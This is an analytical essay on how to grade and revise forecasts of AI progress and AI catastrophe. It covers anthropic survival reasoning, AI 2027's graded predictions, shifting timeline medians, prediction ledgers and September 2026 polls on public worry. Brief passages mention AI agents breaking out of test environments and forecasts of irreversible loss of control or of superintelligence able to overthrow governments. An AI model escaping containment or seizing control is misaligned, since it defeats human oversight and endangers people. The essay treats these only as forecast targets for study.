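Extinction would be strong evidence for Clara, because she gave it a hundred times the probability that Dev did. Your credence in her should then jump to 99%, but you wouldn't be alive to update it. Anyone able to grade an extinction forecast will find that the extinction hasn't happened. So however high the risk is, the public record can contain only misses and forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed.

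Some people go further and argue that survival teaches us nothing, since survivors could not have observed anything else. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* presents one version of this argument, that people much like us could have lived in a far more dangerous world and, with luck, seen much the same history as our ancestors did. The person making the argument admits to worrying that it is "too clever".

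Surviving a predicted catastrophe is probably evidence that the risk was lower than forecast. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you swallow a sugar pill or one that kills 95% of people overnight. If you wake up, you should be about 95% sure that you had the sugar pill, even though you could not have observed your own death. The philosopher Thomas also argues, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, that unobservable catastrophes don't distort our estimates of risk in the way some researchers claim.

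Survivors can also look for near misses. If the danger was great, they should usually find many narrow escapes, so finding very few is some evidence that the danger was small. Forecasts of disasters short of extinction are even easier to check. Many people might survive the irreversible loss of control that Paul Christiano forecasts, and they could confirm that it had happened.

### Averted disasters and unmet conditions

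A decade without catastrophe is weaker evidence against a forecast if people spent that decade preventing the catastrophe. Suppose Clara had given extinction a 40% chance if AI companies carried on as before and 5% if governments forced them to slow down. Suppose also that you were split evenly between her forecast and one that put the risk at zero in both cases. If the companies carried on and humanity survived, your confidence in Clara's forecast should fall from 50% to about 38%. If governments stepped in, it should fall only to about 49%, because survival would then test only her 5% estimate.

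That keeps Clara from being proved wrong, but it doesn't show that she is right. For smaller disasters, she could compare companies that took a precaution with companies that didn't, but she can't do this for extinction because there is only one planet.

Someone checking a catastrophe forecast needs a way to rerun history, but nobody can rerun the 2020s. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can load a saved game, change one decision and see what happens differently.

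Conditional forecasts raise a related problem because their condition may never come true. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have to refund everyone when the condition in a conditional bet isn't met. Scorekeepers should likewise leave such forecasts unscored. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2036, the table above doesn't apply to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds one.

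Even a conditional forecast that comes true can mislead people about causes. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may then do worse after that party's victories than after its defeats, even if its policies help. Similarly, if governments paused AI only when it already looked dangerous, catastrophes could be more common after pauses, and correctly predicting this would not show that pausing is a mistake.

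### Forecasts with nearer deadlines

People who expect a catastrophe usually also expect AI to become very capable soon, and that second prediction can be checked within a year or two. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
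|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
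| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress slightly too early, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

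The worst error was in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on AI Impacts' late 2024 survey, gives 2054 as the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. These are a short list of famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved a problem of this kind about 28 years before the median date.

Other forecasters did little better. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters still put the chance of this happening that year at 5%, even though an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in May (Fortune, 2026). If an event happens, a 5% forecast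 gets a Brier score of 0.90, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

Scores also depend on the exact terms of the question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, and their forecasts can't be marked wrong until a journal has acted.

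Forecasters haven't always underestimated the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents to the same survey underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones in a 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the experts' overall expectations "just right".

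The six misses in Todd's table also share one cause, so as evidence they are closer to one miss than to six. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, so when the fast trend continued, he was too low on several tests at once.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own work in unusual detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI progress through 2027 with numbers that anyone could check later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

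OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging, which gave results between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the method that gave lower scores and published the spreadsheet, which is reassuring because they were grading their own predictions. Someone unconnected to the group also runs an *AI 2027 Tracker*, which lists evidence for and against each prediction.

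By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so events that the scenario fits into a year were taking between 13 and 17 months. This is a smaller forecasting error than it sounds, because the scenario followed its authors' single most likely date for AGI, and their median dates were later.

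In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. These forecasters had one of the best records in the field, yet within three months they had been badly surprised, this time by how fast AI was progressing.

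None of these grades measures how likely a catastrophe is. The scenario has two endings, a "race" that goes very badly and a more hopeful "slowdown", and both begin from roughly the same events. Reality could match the scenario month by month until the two endings diverge without showing which ending is more likely.

### Ledgers of failed predictions

Several websites keep public lists of AI predictions, and most of what they show depends on how they choose their cases.

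On AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), one of the five predictions settled by September had come true. One of the four failures is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The 20% success rate may understate the accuracy of AI forecasts in general, because the site sets out to record the "loudest" predictions, and people who make those are probably more overconfident than most. All five also said that AI would do something by a certain date, so they don't include confident claims about what AI wouldn't do. Gary Marcus made one such claim when, as Todd recalls, he dismissed a July 2025 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy".

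The only forecast the ledger counts as a success is that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Christiano. Yudkowsky only had to think a gold medal more likely than Christiano did to take that side of the bet. He may still have expected AI to fail, so "hit" is a poor description of his forecast.

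The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has only two categories, "falsified" and "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so it can't show how often AI forecasts fail. Some of its deadlines are also doubtful. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably automate certain mental tasks "either now or in the near future", and the archive lists 2021 as the deadline for that prediction.

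*AI Prediction Scorecard* has categories for correct and partly correct predictions, but no place for a probability. If it included Clara's 10% forecast and humanity survived, it would be unfair to mark her wrong and absurd to mark her correct.

Forecasting tournaments already track predictions more fairly. They choose questions before anyone knows the answers, include people who expect little to change, and record how sure each person is.

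### Does being right about AI's progress count?

The strongest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose 169 participants answered questions about both extinction and the next few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

On four tests of AI progress, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and their accuracy across all 38 questions was almost the same. Forecasters' accuracy also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was.

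This is a weak test, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Someone who predicts hydrogen prices well may have no special insight into superintelligence. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, which suggests that the questions gave them little chance to show skill.

A narrower argument supports giving the worriers more credit. The sceptics in the institute's later collaboration relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption works well on most subjects but has failed repeatedly on AI. Sceptics who used it to predict AI's abilities and were wrong have a reason to trust it less when they predict the consequences.

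AI's effects on society have lagged behind its abilities. Forecasters who expected little effect on jobs and economic growth by now were right, which supports the sceptics' view that society changes more gradually than technology. But this doesn't settle what a superintelligence would do.

Suppose recent breakthroughs persuade both Clara and Dev to raise their chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years from 20% to 60%. Clara thinks it would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, so her forecast of that outcome rises from 10% to 30%. Dev thinks the chance would be 0.5%, so his rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Both should be three times as worried as before, but their forecasts still differ by a factor of a hundred. So success at predicting AI's progress is a reason to trust someone's dates, but only a slight reason to trust their view of what happens afterwards.

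Better tests would concern the danger itself. Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that a credible forecast should include the observations that would change it. Clara and Dev could each predict how often AI agents will break out of test environments next year, whether developers' repairs will still work on stronger models, and what governments will do after the first serious accident. Escapes becoming rarer as AI grew more capable would be evidence against Clara's view of a kind no mathematical proof could provide, while the last repair failing on each new model would be evidence against Dev's.

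More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. But Irving expects the most fundamental disputes to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and 2030 falls within the two to ten years in which he thinks people will determine the outcome.

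## How should forecasters change their dates in public?

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, but many people take a changed date as proof that the forecaster never knew anything. The AI Futures Project has met this reaction repeatedly. In the 19 months after publishing the scenario *AI 2027*, it moved its dates later once and then earlier three times.

The changes are hard to follow because the dates are for different milestones. The original forecast was for a superhuman coder, which FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Since December 2025 the group has mostly used the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also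 match the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

### The most likely year

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. While the group was writing it, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for the start of the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, "and because it would be annoying to change".

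The rest of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly.

The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can be much earlier than the median. A forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years. The median is then the end of 2029, but the forecaster can honestly name 2027 as the most likely year while being 75% sure that AGI won't arrive by the end of it.

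### A retreat in the newspapers

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on the last day of the year, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Most of the change came from the group correcting its own modelling, especially its assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. New evidence about AI accounted for less of it. Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085.

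Newspapers reported the new forecast as a retreat. Under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". It also acknowledged that the new forecast contained no guess about when AI might destroy humanity, so the headline described a change to a date that wasn't in the forecast.

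The AI Futures Project replied in late January in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group complained that The Guardian, The Independent and other newspapers had compared its old mode with a new figure based on median assumptions. The same comparison would show a delay of about two and a half years for the imaginary forecaster above, even if the forecaster's beliefs hadn't changed. The newspapers had also treated the date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

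Both complaints are fair, but the group was partly to blame, and admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or new mode "very prominently". Its members' forecasts really had moved later, too. Since the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. An accurate headline would have said that an AI forecaster had made his date about two and a half years later, mostly because he had found problems in his own model.

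### Earlier again

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Its subtitle was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

The group gave specific reasons. It relies heavily on METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but after seeing newer models and a revised test, he concluded that it was doubling every four months. He was also so impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one.

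In August, Lifland and colleagues moved the dates slightly earlier and said they were "somewhat more confident". Their three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive had given similar dates. This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because all three methods fed into the same larger model and could share its mistakes.

One of the three methods shows how much the forecast date depended on judgement. It takes the number of times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one to get the extra speed, and assumes that the extra speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

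Anthropic's staff surveys suggested faster progress. In April, its employees had reported a fourfold speed-up on average, and the group calculated that the surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. With those numbers, the same method gives a date of about May 2027, a year earlier. Kokotajlo had two reasons to doubt the surveys. People probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, and colleagues he respected thought progress was slower.

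### November 2026

On 5 November METR published an investigation of how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

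| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 |

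METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, METR combined many test results into one score and found that since October 2025 the score had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was very uncertain. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this gives the group's figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. With METR's other assumptions, the same calculation gives anything from 1.1 to 2.5.

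Outsiders can't fully check this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls the report "heavily redacted". The public version omits, for example, the evidence behind METR's conclusion that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. Forecasters who change their dates because of the report are partly trusting METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and they should tell readers so.

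Even the group's most aggressive model had given this acceleration less than a 4% chance, so either the model or METR's measurement may be wrong. Suppose you trusted the 4%, and thought METR had a 90% chance of reporting a big acceleration if it was real and a 10% chance of reporting one by mistake if it wasn't. After reading the report, you would put the chance that it was real at 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.096), or about 27%. You would have to distrust the model to be nearly convinced, and that distrust is reasonable given how much the model had changed in a year.

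The group used the model anyway, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods that just extended recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast of 2027 doesn't depend on the model alone.

Lifland and colleagues couldn't fully explain their mistake. They considered wrong parameter values and flaws in the model's structure, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and drew no strong conclusions. They did infer that recent gains in AI's general ability must each have added more to research speed than earlier gains had. The previous December, they had moved their dates later largely because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, a change that made their forecast less accurate if METR is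 right.

### Too late, or too far?

Others changed their minds in the same fortnight. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His two main reasons are AI's progress in fields like mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and evidence, such as METR's, that AI is already speeding up AI research.

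Readers can also see what hasn't changed. In a later episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, having argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities. The new date depends on AI automating AI research first. But Patel gives no probability, so readers can't easily tell how far the forecast has moved.

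Mowshowitz thinks such changes are in the right direction but came months late, though he worries that some people are now overreacting. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work, and he asks what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nobody had built anything close to one by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

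These criticisms are compatible, since someone who has ignored a year of gradual evidence may give too much weight to the report that finally gets their attention. The AI Futures Project had already moved its dates earlier in April and August, so it wasn't ignoring the evidence. But its treatment of Anthropic's staff surveys fits Mowshowitz's complaint.

There were also reasons to distrust the surveys. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees reported that AI was making them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, the typical researcher would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, which implies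 a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Tadepalli had published an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, so this was also a public change of mind, made within about two weeks. It got less attention than the more dramatic, alarming revisions.

Other forecasters still expect a longer wait:

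- Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in late November, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. The tasks that AI completes there 80% of the time are far shorter than the forecasts imply. *AI 2027* overestimates their length by a factor of more than 100.
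- FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast with the scenario's authors, put the superhuman coder in 2032. In April it moved that date to 2031.

METR published some reassuring results two weeks after its report. It had asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This kind of judgement separates a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder, so anyone who moved their forecast earlier because of the first report had some reason to move it slightly later after the second.

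### Changes you can see coming

According to probability theory, your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you already know that next month's news will make you more worried, you should be more worried now.

For example, a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and is waiting for an evaluator's report. She sees a 30% chance that the report will be alarming, which would raise her forecast to 75%. To obey the rule, she must go down to 25% if it isn't alarming, because 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%. If she would stay at 40% after a report that isn't alarming, her current forecast is already too low.

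This is the logic behind Mowshowitz's question. A forecaster who was nearly certain that METR would find a large acceleration should have changed their dates very little when it did. One who was surprised was right to change them a lot, but should also have been ready to move them the other way if METR had found no acceleration. Tadepalli calls people's changes "suspiciously asymmetric". Forecasters can use the rule to check this by writing down beforehand what they would believe after each possible result.

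The rule applies to probabilities and to the average of a forecast's possible dates, but an honest forecaster's median can drift. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving every year, for ever. The median is always in the seventh year from now, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. The average date is year 10, and it does follow the rule. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in year 1 and a 90% chance that the expected date moves to year 11, which averages to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.

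Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved faster than that. It went from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later, moving later four times in a row. The passing of time might account for about one of those three and a half years. Before that, Lifland's median had moved in the opposite direction five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each change were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go the same way one time in 16. Such a streak doesn't prove a mistake, but a forecaster who notices one should ask whether the next change is predictable and, if it is, make it immediately.

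Forecasts that keep swinging back and forth also break the rule, because each swing makes the next one predictable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AI timelines* describes expert opinion moving towards earlier dates around the start of 2025, later dates during that year, and earlier dates again in early 2026, while AI became steadily more useful.

Overreaction can be measured by squaring each of a forecaster's changes, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, and adding up the squares. If she obeys the rule, the sum should average p × (1 − p), where p is her starting probability. From 40%, that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. A swing of 30 percentage points adds 0.09, so three of them exceed that average. One forecaster might exceed it by bad luck, but a whole group that usually does is overreacting to the news.

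### Changed forecasts and moved goalposts

Forecasters can honestly change the probability or date they gave for an event, but they are moving the goalposts if they change the event itself, or what they claim to have said about it, so that the old forecast no longer counts as wrong.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the test score that he thought an Automated Coder would need, but he didn't change the milestone itself. A company would still have to prefer losing all its human software engineers to giving up AI for coding. The change looks suspicious at first, but he revised only his estimate of which score corresponds to that milestone. He would have moved the goalposts if he had declared that AI with a one-year score was an Automated Coder, whatever companies thought of it.

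Forecasters can move their dates more easily when the original forecast was vague. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while others sound less sure. Anthropic can later point to whichever statements fit the outcome.

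The AI Futures Project could do something similar with its dates. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the group will deserve credit for its November forecast, but its much later dates from January 2026 should count against it. The "After All" in the November post's title links the new forecast to the scenario and leaves out the later dates in between. The group is franker in the post itself, writing near the top that the acceleration was "very unexpected".

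### What to publish

A forecaster should give a range as well as a median. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was only about two years earlier than Lifland's, but Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, and Lifland gave it the same chance by October 2070. Medians can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Erdil's median of 2040 is 13 years later than Kokotajlo's 2027, but Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. According to Patel, they agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that either number was high enough to require a serious plan.

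Forecasters should keep the same milestone from one forecast to the next, or report both the old and the new one for a while. Mowshowitz lists six things that a "timeline" can measure, from the first AI with a certain ability to the death of every human. Confusing two of them can create the appearance of an alarming trend where there is none. In September, Paul Christiano put the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI within a year at 4%. In November, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. His worry may well have grown, but these numbers don't show that it grew eightfold, because the first is an unconditional forecast of a catastrophe and the second is a conditional forecast of an ability.

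Forecasters should keep their old forecasts where people can find them. The AI Futures Project's January post lists Kokotajlo's AGI medians back to 2018, when his was about 2070, and Lifland's back to 2021. Lifland writes that he forgets why he made two of his changes in 2024, though he suspects that spending time with people who expected AGI sooner influenced one of them. The list also has to combine different milestones, since Kokotajlo's figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return" and one from 2023 was for automating remote jobs.

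Forecasters who change their dates should explain why. One reader commented on the LessWrong copy of the January post that the group's disagreements with its past selves would be more interesting than the changes in its dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains its change well. It says that two models beating expectations wasn't much of a reason to change a forecast, because some variation is normal, but that the next model beat expectations again. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people often merge, moving strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that this would set off an intelligence explosion.

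The timing of revisions also matters. The AI Futures Project planned to publish one every quarter, which is a good idea because a forecaster with a schedule can't hold back an embarrassing change. But its August update was late, and it rushed out the November one because it was urgent. If forecasters publish alarming changes within days and let reassuring ones wait, the public will see a more frightening forecast than the forecasters believe.

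Forecasters should try to get corrections to the people who heard the original claim. The AI Futures Project blog shows 65 likes for the January clarification and 188 for the model that the newspapers had misreported. Likes are a crude measure of readership, but the newspapers' readers were unlikely to see either post. Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, six weeks before the group's forecast changed substantially. A letter to the subcommittee would update its members better than another blog post.

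### Was "AI 2027" a fair title?

A detailed story needs dates, and the most likely year is a natural choice. Alexander disclosed this choice in his announcement. He gave it the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and explained the gap between mode and median further down.

The mode still has weaknesses as a headline number. It can be quite unlikely, as in the example above, where it had a 20% chance, and it depends on how the forecaster divides up time. For example, the most likely single year could be 2027 even if the most likely decade were the 2030s.

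The authors have also been imprecise about what they meant. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland said they had tried to write what they thought was most likely, but that people could debate whether that meant "the median or the mode or whatever". In a LessWrong discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a reader argued that a story built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event will tend to run too fast, because a step can run late by much more than it can finish early. If ten steps each most likely take two months but take four on average, the story lasts 20 months, while the real events would last 40 on average. One of the scenario's authors replied that by "mode" he had meant only the most likely year.

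The title was fair to people who read the scenario as one possible future, but many more people saw only the title and would have taken it as the date when the authors expected these things to happen. Most of the team expected them later. The authors added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword about nine months after publication. They could have avoided much of the confusion by putting one line under the title from the start: "A fast scenario. Our median dates range from 2028 to the early 2030s."

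## How much distress do grim AI forecasts cause?

Several reports in September 2026 assumed that warnings of extinction from AI had frightened people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reported a poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That result shows how big people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it.

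People can believe a catastrophe is possible without worrying about it, as most of us do with asteroids. They can also worry and still sleep well. Clinical distress is fear or low mood that persists and makes it hard to work, study or look after a family. People may also change their behaviour, for example by joining a protest, whether or not they are distressed.

Belief, worry, clinical distress and behaviour each need their own evidence. Polls measure belief when people estimate the size of a risk, and roughly measure worry when people say how concerned they are. Researchers often start looking for clinical distress with a screening questionnaire such as the GAD-7, on which people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of seven symptoms of anxiety, such as being unable to stop worrying. A high score is a reason for a clinician to assess the person, not a diagnosis. Records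 of what people did are better evidence of behaviour than their own predictions of what they would do.

### The polls after the warnings

These five polls of American adults all took place in the three weeks after Coxon's post.

| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | Sample | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Belief |
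| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | 55% want AI companies to stop or slow development | Policy preference |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | 39% think AI is having a negative impact on society | Opinion of AI |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Worry |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | 64% think AI is developing too fast | Opinion of its pace |

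According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), POLITICO's 63% combines the 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

"Moderate" is vague, and the result doesn't specify a time frame. In an earlier survey, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and the median was about 15%. It is harder to explain why 17% are "almost certain", since only about one in twenty of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question in 2023 put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 70% or more. Either a sizeable part of the public is gloomier than nearly all researchers,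 or some people use "almost certain" loosely in online polls.

The poll question that comes closest to measuring worry is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easy to agree with, since someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Much of this worry is therefore about human misuse of AI rather than the runaway superintelligence in most extinction forecasts.

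*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the share of people who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to a new high of 39% in September. People can think this without feeling anxious, so the figure doesn't measure the anxiety in the headline. The rise could also be chance. The September poll has a margin of error of three percentage points, and if August's was similar, the margin on the change is about four points.

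In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Yet the Quinnipiac University Poll reports that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March. If the warnings upset people a great deal, their answers to that question didn't show it.

Small differences in wording can change poll results more than a month of alarming news does. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) sets out the CBS and Quinnipiac questions side by side. In the CBS poll, 55% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and about a week later 77% said so to Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac's option included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes stopping or slowing sound like a reasonable precaution, while the CBS options gave no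 such reason.

### An old belief

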